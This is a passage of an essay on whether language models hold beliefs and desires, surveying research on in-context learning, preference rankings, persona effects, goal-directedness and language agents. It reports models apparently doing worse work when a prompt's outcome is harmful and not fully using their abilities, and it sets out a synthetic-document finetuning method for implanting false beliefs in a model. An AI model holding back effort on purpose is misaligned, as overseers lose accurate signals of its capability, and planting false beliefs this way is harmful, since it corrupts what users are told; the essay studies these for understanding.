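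*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests how copying and abstract rules may be related. It identifies heads that replace particular tokens with something like variables, heads that continue the pattern of variables, and heads that look up the token to produce. Given "cat, dog, cat" and then "sun, moon", a model could use these heads to infer that the first item should repeat, then look up that item, "sun". The heads that continue the pattern resemble induction heads that work on variables instead of words, and their output resembles a function vector.

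### Recognising a familiar task

A model might also use the examples only to recognise a task it learned in training. In an early experiment supporting this, Sewon Min and her colleagues gave the example inputs random labels, and accuracy hardly fell. A model learning the task from the labels should have done much worse. The examples seem mainly to have shown the model what sort of text and answers to expect.

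Sang Michael Xie and colleagues developed this idea into a theory in which the model behaves as if it were inferring which hidden task produced the examples. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the labels have their usual meanings, and each example with a reversed label is nine times as likely if someone has reversed the labels. The odds fall to 11 to 1 after one reversed example, about 1.2 to 1 after two and about 0.14 to 1 after three. The probability that the labels are reversed is then about 88 per cent, and a few more reversed examples should make it almost certain.

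Other researchers think that transformers can learn in a way that resembles training. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and asks what goes with 3. A learner could assume a rule of the form *y* = *wx*, start with *w* = 0, and make one correction like the spam filter's, but using both examples at once. With a step size of 0.2, which happens to suit this problem, it gets:

*w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

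The prediction for 3 is therefore 2 × 3 = 6. But we can get the same prediction without calculating *w* at all, by adding up the answers in the prompt:

(0.2 × 1 × 3) × 2 + (0.2 × 2 × 3) × 4 = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6

Each earlier answer counts in proportion to the product of its own input and the new input. A simplified attention head, whose shares need not add up to 1, can calculate exactly this sum by comparing the new input with the earlier ones and adding up their answers in those proportions. One layer can therefore have the same effect as one correction to a weight, although no weight in the network changes.

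According to *Context Collapse* (2026), separate studies by Ekin Akyürek, Johannes von Oswald and their colleagues showed that transformers trained on such number problems approximate gradient descent, and other researchers showed that several layers can carry out several steps of it. These results don't prove that a large language model does the same when it reads film reviews.

The results with labels suggest that language models both recognise tasks and learn from examples. A model can only learn from the prompt that "foo" goes with bad reviews. But *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models learn arbitrary labels more slowly than normal ones, and reversed labels more slowly still. With reversed labels, their predictions also stopped improving even though further examples kept contradicting the usual meanings, whereas an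 ideal reasoner would have grown more certain of the new ones. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" exchanged. They did badly when given only examples in the prompt, and much better when researchers also trained them on the task.

### Keeping track of a changing situation

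Stories and games, unlike a list of labelled reviews, involve situations that change. To follow one, a reader has to keep track of the current state, which the latest words may not mention. Several studies have looked inside transformers for a record of that state.

The best-known example concerns Othello, a board game in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. Captured discs change colour, so a square can change colour several times after someone first plays on it. In 2023 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of moves, without a picture of the board or a list of the rules. Millière and Buckner report that later work showed that simple probes could read the state of the board from the network's activity. When researchers altered the activity so that a square changed colour, the network's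 predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The altered board didn't match the transcript, so the network must have been using its record of the board and not only the list of moves.

However, the network may maintain this record through many local rules rather than a single procedure. Further studies found a large collection of such rules, which some researchers call a "bag of heuristics". The rules sometimes conflict, but together they usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that the network plays out future moves in advance, as the Sokoban agent seems to.

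If a story says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, a language model has to keep track of which person goes with which city to say where Bob lives. Millière and Buckner describe work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt on how language models make these connections. The models appear to add one abstract marker to the vectors for Alice and Paris and a different one to those for Bob and Rome, so that matching markers link each person to the right city.

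They also describe a study of longer chains, in which Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs where one variable might take its value from a second, which had taken its value from a third. By altering the network's activity, Wu's team showed that certain heads passed information along the chain, whichever variables and values it contained. Early in training, the network relied on shortcuts tied to particular contents, and it developed the general method later. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to follow changing assignments, though a network trained only on such programs may not work like a language model trained on ordinary text.

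In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences produced by random processes with hidden states, and compared the transformers' activity with the probabilities that an ideal observer would calculate. One process repeatedly produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows where a new group of three begins. The first digit doesn't help the observer predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer should remember the first digit because it will help predict the third.

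Shai and colleagues calculated how an observer who knew the process would update the probabilities of its hidden states after each token. They found that a linear formula could recover these probabilities from the transformer's activity. The activity also distinguished between situations that gave the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. A transformer can access earlier tokens when predicting later ones, so it isn't obvious that it would have to compute this information in advance.

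Researchers use "belief state" as a technical term for the ideal observer's list of probabilities. In the earlier calculation, the list was 88 per cent that the labels are reversed and 12 per cent that they are normal. A belief state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future of the sequence, and any good predictor could have one, even without desires. To have a belief in the ordinary sense, the network would also have to use this information to decide how to get something it wanted. Shai's method of reading probabilities from activity doesn't by itself show what the network uses them for, so the Othello experiments are stronger on this point.

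### What would the model believe?

If a model that follows reversed labels has learned a belief from its prompt, that belief must be something like "in this list, 'negative' goes with praise", not "funny films are bad". Similarly, someone who agrees to shake their head for "yes" during a game doesn't change their mind about anything else. We could test the model by asking it, after the examples, whether it would recommend one of the films labelled "negative". If it said no because of the label, it would have misunderstood the list in a way we couldn't see from its earlier answers.

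There is fairly good evidence that language models respond to evidence in their prompts. More reversed examples usually have more effect. LLaMA's accuracy on reviews fell by five to ten points after one reversed example and by more than forty after eight. The effect also depends on what the examples have in common. But old associations limit how much many models change their answers. These models may still have learned the new rule. People asked to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour also make mistakes, although they know what to do.

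Recombination is harder to judge. Researchers study it by training networks on a limited set of sentences and testing them on new combinations. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers do almost perfectly when a familiar word appears in a new place within a familiar structure, but they mostly fail when the structure itself is new, such as a longer chain of phrases than any in training. Some of these failures seem to come from accidental features of the tests, and performance improves considerably when researchers remove those features.

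In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, so it had to work out the rules of each new one from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy and made some of the same mistakes. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations and couldn't repeat an action more times than its training had included. In another study, language models had a general circuit for drawing conclusions from premises, but what they had learned about the world could override it when a valid conclusion was false. Similarly, people are more likely to accept a bad argument if its conclusion is believable. So a model may be able to combine pieces of information without always doing so, and one wrong answer doesn't show which ability it lacks.

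An induction head on its own clearly fails Bennett's unity condition, because one rule covers everything it does: when a token recurs, make whatever followed it last time more likely. No rule of that kind covers the model that labels reviews. Favourable reviews all praise a film but may have no words in common, much as the signs of danger in Bennett's example of the alarm-calling animal shared no sight or sound. Even a network that is a "bag of heuristics" could still meet the condition, since Bennett allowed many mechanisms to serve one goal as long as this was no accident, and training can ensure that it isn't.

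The condition also requires a goal, and in-context learning provides little evidence of one. The experiments change which answer fits the examples, but none includes a devaluation test. Saying that the model wants to continue the pattern doesn't help predict its answer, because we would say this whatever pattern it continued. We need different tests to find out whether models have more specific preferences and whether these survive a change of persona.

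### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people think all this evidence is irrelevant because a language model only predicts the next word. Shanahan gives a careful version of the argument. When we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, he writes, we are really asking which words are most likely to follow that question, given the statistics of human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, just as "the Shire" is a good answer after "Frodo Baggins returned to". The first is true of the real world and the second of a fictional one, but the model's task is the same. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He also thinks it is misleading to say that examples in a prompt teach a model to reason, because the model is completing a pattern.

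He argues that further training on people's preferences makes little difference. When we prompt the model after this training, we are asking which words are likely and would also please the people who rate its answers. If the raters favour neutral descriptions of a controversial politician, the model will produce "a well-known politician", but we don't learn from this what it thinks of him.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that explaining a model's behaviour by prediction need not rule out explaining it by beliefs. We can explain a person's behaviour by their neurons and also by what they believe, and most people don't think the first explanation refutes the second. Anyone who thinks the prediction explanation rules out beliefs in language models should explain why the neural one doesn't rule them out in people. Predicting the next word also involves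 many different tasks. To continue "2 + 2 =", a model has to do some arithmetic or remember the answer, and the word "predicts" covers both.

The same vagueness makes the next-word explanation uninformative, because it fits any answer a model gives. It fits both text-davinci-002, which usually followed the reversed labels, and the GPT-3 models, which didn't. Grzankowski and colleagues consider the objection that the explanation does predict that models will fail when a familiar problem changes slightly. They answer that this prediction comes from the separate hypothesis that models rely on shallow patterns. A system trained to predict words might rely on such patterns, or it might learn something more general. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of ruling out the second possibility from the training alone.

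Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, object that Shanahan's description leaves out how models represent grammar and the relations between concepts. They recommend asking when it is useful to attribute understanding to a model, as we do with other people, whose mental states we can't observe. This is close to Dennett's view. Shanahan himself doesn't mind people saying that a model "knows" something as convenient shorthand.

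The reply is persuasive against the bare slogan, but Shanahan has a further argument. He thinks something can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in response to evidence from the world. He therefore distinguishes the model from the larger system that contains it. Even a simple chatbot needs extra software to manage turns in the conversation, and this software may add hidden text to make the model answer like a helpful assistant. Shanahan thinks it is a mistake even to ask whether the model alone has beliefs. He thinks the question makes sense for the whole chatbot, but that the answer for a simple one is still no.

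Shanahan finds the idea more compelling for a system that consults reliable sources and corrects its model accordingly. He also imagines one that makes guesses about a picture, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and retrains itself to avoid the false ones. A robot can test what it says more directly. In SayCan, a language model suggests useful steps for clearing up a spill, such as finding a sponge, while another part of the system uses the robot's sensors to judge which steps are currently possible. Shanahan remains cautious even here, because the robot uses language in so few ways and didn't learn it through a shared life with other speakers.

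Grzankowski and colleagues would ask Shanahan to show that such contact with the world is necessary for belief, since cognitive scientists disagree about such requirements. In-context learning also weakens the contrast a little, because a model changes its answers when its prompt contains new information. Someone who follows a distant war only through letters can have beliefs about it without being able to check them. But they can notice when two letters disagree, ask for another, and compare what they read with what they know of war and the letter-writers. A model on its own can do some of this within a text, but it can't look for information elsewhere. Shanahan's distinction is therefore useful even to people who reject his conclusion, since a search engine may give a model that ability.

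Grzankowski and colleagues defend only what they call modest inflationism, the view that we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models on undemanding accounts of those states, but should be much more careful about attributing consciousness. Their example of an undemanding account is one like Fodor's. They accept that human belief may involve more than an inner state with the right content and causal powers, but argue that such a state would still be a real, if simpler, mental state.

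Fodor's conditions are harder to meet than "undemanding" suggests, because a state with the causal powers of a belief must be able to work together with desires. Othello-GPT's record of the board has something like the right content, and it guides which moves the network predicts. But the network was trained to predict the moves in the transcripts, good or bad, so the record doesn't lead it to favour winning moves over blunders.

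## A language model whose answers change with the wording

Following a pattern in a prompt is weak evidence that a language model wants anything, so researchers have also asked models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, and it chose whichever they listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money regardless of order, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always chose the car. Its answers therefore depended partly on the options and partly on their order, which has no bearing on which option is better.

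### Evidence, personas and irrelevant details

Suppose a model says that it would take the car. Three kinds of change to the prompt might lead it to take the money instead:

- New evidence: the prompt now mentions that the car has no engine.
- A new persona, meaning the character that the model presents in the conversation: the prompt tells it to answer as someone who can't drive.
- An irrelevant detail: the money now comes first in the list.

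If the model responds to the missing engine, that supports attributing beliefs to it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) discusses Grace Helton's argument that nobody believes something unless they could change their mind when faced with strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein think that in-context learning meets this condition. Models lose what they have learned when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. This is right, but only for what a model represents while it is processing a prompt. They accept that on Helton's view the information stored in the weights might not count as belief.

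If the model picks whichever option comes first, "it wants the car" will predict the wrong answer half the time. This is evidence against attributing that preference to the model, though the same model might reliably prefer a car to a bicycle.

A change of persona is harder to interpret. A model may answer consistently when playing either a person who can't drive or a racing driver. Its answers aren't arbitrary, but they don't show whether the model itself wants a car or only the characters do.

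It isn't always obvious whether an experimenter has changed only a question's wording or also what it asks. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how four large models ranked films when asked about their preferences in different wordings. The rankings were similar, with average correlations between 0.843 and 0.884, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But when the researchers asked for recommendations for a general audience, the correlation with the original rankings fell to about 0.3. This drop isn't a sign of instability, since someone who loves slow, gloomy films may well recommend something else for a family evening.

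### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They put each question in both orders, usually ten times, and averaged the answers. They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices. Each outcome has an average value, *μ*, and a variance, *σ*², which allows for choices that differ from one occasion to the next. The probability that a model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then:

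*P* = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

Φ turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the car's average value is 1, the money's is 0 and both variances are 0.5, then the fraction equals 1. The model should then choose the car about 84 per cent of the time.

The scores also predicted choices that the researchers had held back, more accurately for larger models. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a car, a car to money and money to a parrot. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. GPT-4o's ranking changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question after long passages about software. When asked open questions, such as which painting to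 save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were disturbing. For example, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

They don't think GPT-4o's habit of choosing the first option undermines this conclusion. In their view, a model that always picks "A" is expressing indifference, because the prompt gives it no other way to do so. The car example supports them, since the habit disappeared when one option became clearly better. A shopper faced with two identical tins may likewise always take the nearer one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position also mattered in choices between investments when the options were identical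 or nearly so, but cycles were rare or absent in every model.

Their statistical argument for the same interpretation is less convincing. Averaging the two orders made the scores fit the choices better, but it would do so whether the models were indifferent or merely biased towards a letter. Indifference is also unlikely to explain choices that never depend on what is on offer. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such effects are strong in models with fewer than 32 billion weights but almost absent in models that reason at length before answering.

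### When the format of a question changes the answer

An average can hide large effects. Suppose a model chooses the parrot over the car 90 per cent of the time when the parrot comes first and 30 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 60 per cent, so the model counts as preferring the parrot, even though the order of the options usually decides its answer.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured how much such details matter. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o, and changed only the format. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and the model had to answer with either a number or words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the surveys.

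So format can affect a model's answers more than nationality affects people's. But to conclude that models are less stable than people, we would also need to know how much the same format changes affect people's answers.

In another experiment, the models judged cover letters. Their ratings changed when they had to give reasons first and when the prompt called them a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. This is weaker evidence of instability than the survey results. Thinking about a question can reasonably change someone's answer, and an applicant might look for different things in a letter than a manager would.

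Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also counted neutral answers when models compared values such as privacy and security. It put each question in five wordings so that the share of neutral answers would reflect the model's uncertainty rather than the effect of one particular phrasing.

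Forcing the model to choose may have turned a very slight tendency into an apparent ranking of human lives. But developers also train models to give acceptable answers, and "No preference" is the acceptable answer here. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o might deny valuing some nationalities more if someone asked it outright. An experimenter could test for the preference indirectly, for example by asking the model to plan the distribution of medical supplies after a series of floods and changing only the names of the countries between prompts.

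Language models can also give inconsistent answers when asked for exact amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No model's answers fit a single set of values. However, the models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so their answers may show inconsistent beliefs about a customer rather than inconsistent desires.

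People's choices depend on wording too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble that might save everyone or nobody. When the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, most people preferred the gamble. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a survey in which 15 people rated how harmful it would be to answer certain requests. Rewording two of the requests moved the average rating by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. But one version of a request about finding weaknesses in an app mentioned that the user was studying security testing, which is arguably relevant.

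Not every superficial change affects people much. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them, and changing the order of the items shifted their ratings by at most 1.4 points.

We conclude from Tversky and Kahneman's result that many people have no settled view about that gamble. We still attribute desires to them, because we know from the rest of their behaviour that they want to stay alive, eat and see their children. Similarly, if a language model's answer changes with the format, we shouldn't attribute to it the preference that the answer seemed to express. But we have much less other behaviour from which to establish what else it wants.

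### The model, the persona or the conversation

Mazeika and colleagues also told a model that it was a particular American politician before asking for its choices. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, researchers used a single word to give Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the persona of a student, and price alone then predicted every choice it made.

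These changes are orderly, so they are quite different from picking whichever option comes first. But it would be odd to say one model wants both what Sanders wants and what Trump wants. We could say the model has no political desires of its own, only an ability to answer as various people would. The politicians' preferences would then belong to the personas it adopts.

In a 2023 paper on role play, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested treating a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can use words like "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them literally to the system. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says they have thought of an object normally has one in mind. A chatbot may say the same, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, so its claim to have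 thought of an object was true only of the character.

This describes twenty questions well, and a model that answers as Trump, but it may not cover everything. An actor who plays Hamlet doesn't want revenge but does want to remember the lines, and we explain the performance partly by what the actor wants. If a model plays every character in a helpful and polite way, we may need to attribute something to whatever is playing them. Whether a model is only playing a role also doesn't depend on how accurately it plays it, and even inaccurate role play can be orderly. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries would, the models' answers differed from people's answers much more than people's answers differed between countries.

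Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. One of their two replies is that each conversation involves a separate agent. If you ask a model for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent has no interest in poetry, but we can still explain its moves by its desire to win. This fits the way people use chatbots, but it doesn't explain why thousands of separate conversations may reveal the same preferences. The obvious explanation is that they all use the same weights. A user can also change the persona halfway through a conversation, and it seems strange to say that one agent then disappears and another takes its place.

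Their other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. This could be true, but we would need to know in advance which answer would please which user. Otherwise we could explain any answer this way, just as we could explain the scream of the animal in Bennett's example by saying it thinks the noise will kill an eagle.

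One model may also contain several preference rankings at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that circular choices are a sign of this. Suppose a model draws equally on three rankings: parrot, car, money; car, money, parrot; and money, parrot, car. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three put the parrot above the car, two put the car above the money, and two put the money above the parrot, so the model's overall preferences are circular. It would then be better to attribute the preferences to whatever produces each ranking. Looking inside the model might show what that is.

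### Spoiling a reward for a language model

A model's choice between "A" and "B" shows only which answer the model gives. The rats in the devaluation experiments not only indicated that they disliked the pellets but also stopped working for them. If a model's preference is a desire, it should likewise affect what the model does to bring about the preferred outcome.

The easiest version of the test would be to tell a model in the prompt that solving puzzles earns gold stars, then tell it that gold stars are now worthless and see whether it stops. This would be much weaker than the test with rats. Adams and Dickinson changed what their rats liked, and the rats had to work out what this meant for the lever. The sentence about gold stars describes a situation without changing what the model likes. The model was trained on many texts in which people stop working for things that have become worthless,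 so it could predict what a sensible person would do next without ever wanting gold stars. The sentence may also hint that the experimenter expects it to stop.

A closer equivalent would change the model itself through training:

1. Train a model to play a text game in which the left door leads to blue tokens and the right door leads to green ones.
2. Make two copies. In separate training that never mentions doors, teach one copy to avoid blue tokens and the other to avoid green ones, and check that both aversions are equally strong.
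3. Return both copies to the doors, without showing them any tokens, and see which door each one opens.

If each copy avoided the door that used to lead to the tokens it now avoids, it would have combined two things it had learned separately, where the door led and which tokens to avoid. The two copies would also be identical before the second stage, which nobody can arrange with rats.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Each model's choices fitted a ranking, which predicted held-back choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese.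 The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other.

Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered. The researchers also ran three comparisons that did not depend on the model's ranking:

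| Prompt tested | Compared with | How often the judges preferred the work from the tested prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is no better than chance. The models could evidently do better work, because they did when the prompt asked for effort, and the judges could tell the difference. So the rankings don't seem to have given the models a reason to try harder.

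This is fairly strong evidence against treating the rankings as desires that motivate this kind of work, but it doesn't show that the models have no desires. A conscientious translator can prefer one charity to another and still work just as carefully for clients who support either. The models may also not have taken the sponsor seriously. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, they could then have lacked the belief that good work would bring about the outcome, rather than the desire for it. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may therefore guide some of a model's choices without affecting its effort.

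The finding that models did worse work when the outcome was harmful is more suggestive, since it looks as if they were holding back. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so harmful words in the prompt might lower the quality of the writing directly, much as a stimulus triggers a habit. An experimenter could test this by mentioning the same harmful cause in a sentence saying that the sponsor had decided not to fund it.

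### Whether a model uses its abilities

Low effort is hard to recognise unless we know what a model can do. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities to achieve a goal. Suppose a model has to stack the two heaviest boxes in a room, and separate tests of weighing and stacking show that it could succeed 80 per cent of the time. If it succeeds only 50 per cent of the time because it doesn't weigh all the boxes, it isn't using its abilities fully. The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that required them to combine several abilities, and found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

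This usefully corrects the idea that a model's score on a task shows how much it is aiming at the goal. But the goals came from the prompt, and a model that isn't fully directed at them may still have other desires, just as an employee who does as little as possible at work may have strong desires about the weekend.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tested whether irrelevant changes distracted an agent from its goal. The agent coped well when the researchers altered its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to achieve something else first. However, cues that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task could distract it. A single overall score would not have shown this difference. Such distinctions matter outside the laboratory because investigators of incidents in 2026, including the research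 organisation METR in August, have described AI agents' motives when explaining the agents' actions.

### Many beliefs and one desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) adopts a view close to Dennett's and offers an explanation that would make many of these results unsurprising. He asked ChatGPT several questions about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It said that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that someone who wanted to visit the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could predict these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married there. In another trial it said Paris, so the belief wasn't entirely stable, but Frankish accepts that models make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves.

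Frankish finds no comparable reason to attribute to a language model the desires that usually lead people to speak. We tell people things because we are social creatures who need their cooperation, but a language model has no needs that informing or comforting us would meet. He concludes that its replies are moves in what he calls the chat game, in which the player has to produce responses that people would find informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, a chatbot replies because it wants to play this game, just as a chess computer makes moves because it wants to play chess. He calls the chatbot "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because it has a great many beliefs and only this one basic desire.

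Instructions in the prompt can change the rules of the game, as when a user asks for an answer in verse. Frankish could say that asking the model to adopt a persona, such as a student, also changes what counts as a good move without giving the model that persona's desires. He could also explain why models don't write better essays for causes they rank highly. The ranking came from answers that were themselves moves in the game, whereas a plea for effort changes what counts as a good reply.

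If we assume a model wants to play the chat game, we can predict more than if we assume it wants to continue whatever pattern is in the prompt. We can predict that it will normally give a true answer about Balzac's wedding, even when a false one would read just as well. But we can't predict which of two equally cooperative replies it will choose, and models' choices between outcomes are often of this kind. If models reliably preferred some outcomes in such cases, we would need to attribute more to them than this one desire, or explain the preferences as further rules of the game.

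Frankish considers whether people might be playing the chat game too, and answers that we attribute more desires to people because their words are connected with so much else they do. This was a good answer for chatbots that could only reply, but it also gives us a reason to look at systems that do more. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large task into smaller ones, edit files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that the fault is in a particular file.

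Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goal, the agent usually starts each session without memory of the last, and its behaviour reflects a mixture of training and instructions that may not amount to a single set of desires. The first reason seems to me the weakest, since an employee can adopt a goal that someone else suggested. The lack of memory is a more serious objection to the claim that the agent has lasting desires, but not to the claim that it has desires within a single session.

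### Agents that keep their goals in writing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that there is a strong case for attributing beliefs and desires to what they call language agents. A language agent combines a language model with files that last from day to day and record its observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. A program selects the relevant sentences and passes them to the model, which uses them to form a plan.

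Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their answers in its plans. We would struggle to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party, so the case fits Bennett's idea that a goal should unite otherwise different actions.

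Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that most theories of belief and desire support attributing these states to such agents. The exceptions include theories that treat consciousness as part of believing or desiring. If a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, for example, an agent that can't feel anything has no desires. On Schwitzgebel's theory, an agent that isn't conscious could still be an in-between case.

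The files also deal with a problem for Block's lookup table, which had no single record of the name of Aunt Bertha's husband. If an experimenter changes one sentence in a language agent's file, everything that depends on it can change. Suppose the agent has recorded that one neighbour plays the guitar and another owns a large table. If we replaced its plan for a party with a plan to start a band, the agent should visit the guitarist rather than the neighbour with the table. It would be combining the same information with a different desire, as Starzak and Newen require.

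A sceptic could object that this is only the gold-star test again, since the program copies the new sentence into the prompt and the model would make suitable plans for any character with that goal. That is fair if we are asking what the language model wants. But for the agent as a whole, the sentence is part of its own record of what it is trying to do, rather than a message from an experimenter. Editing it is more like changing a rat's taste for pellets than like telling the rat about them.

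On this view, the desire for a party belongs to the whole system, including its files, rather than to the language model or a single conversation. If engineers replaced the model with another company's and kept the files, the agent would probably still send the invitations, perhaps in a slightly different style.

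## A language model trained to accept a false fact

An experimenter can change what a language agent does by editing one sentence in its files. A language model's weights contain no such sentences, but researchers can change the information in them by training the model further. For example, they can train a model that correctly answers that cakes bake at about 350°F (177°C) to answer 450°F (232°C) instead. The prompt then contains no claim about baking temperatures for the model to copy or play along with. If the model still uses the higher temperature when it programs an oven or plans a bakery's budget, that is better evidence of a belief than anything it does with a claim just placed in its prompt.

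### How to implant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of getting a model to accept a false claim:

- Prompting: another language model wrote 20 sets of instructions for each claim, all meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the set that worked best.
- Direct editing: a method called AlphaEdit changes the weights that link a subject to an answer, such as "the best temperature for baking a cake" to "450°F".
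- Synthetic document finetuning: the researchers train the model further on invented documents that take the claim for granted.

The last method has three steps:

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with reasons for it and some of its consequences.
2. A language model writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, each about 500 tokens long.
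3. The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the next token in all of these texts. They also start each invented document with a tag that the model doesn't have to predict. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

Unlike a prompt, training changes the model's weights, so a false claim learned this way can affect every later conversation, and nothing in the text of those conversations shows where it came from. Models also get most of their ordinary knowledge by learning to predict documents.

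The invented documents work best when they are consistent and varied. A model trained only on paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions, but it used the claim much less in other tasks. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference. Some documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's acceptance of obviously false claims but had little or no effect on the others. A person who read 40,000 articles with that notice at the top would presumably not come to believe them. So even if the training produces beliefs, it doesn't produce them through anything like a person's judgement of which sources to trust.

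### Which claims took hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims were of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
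| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

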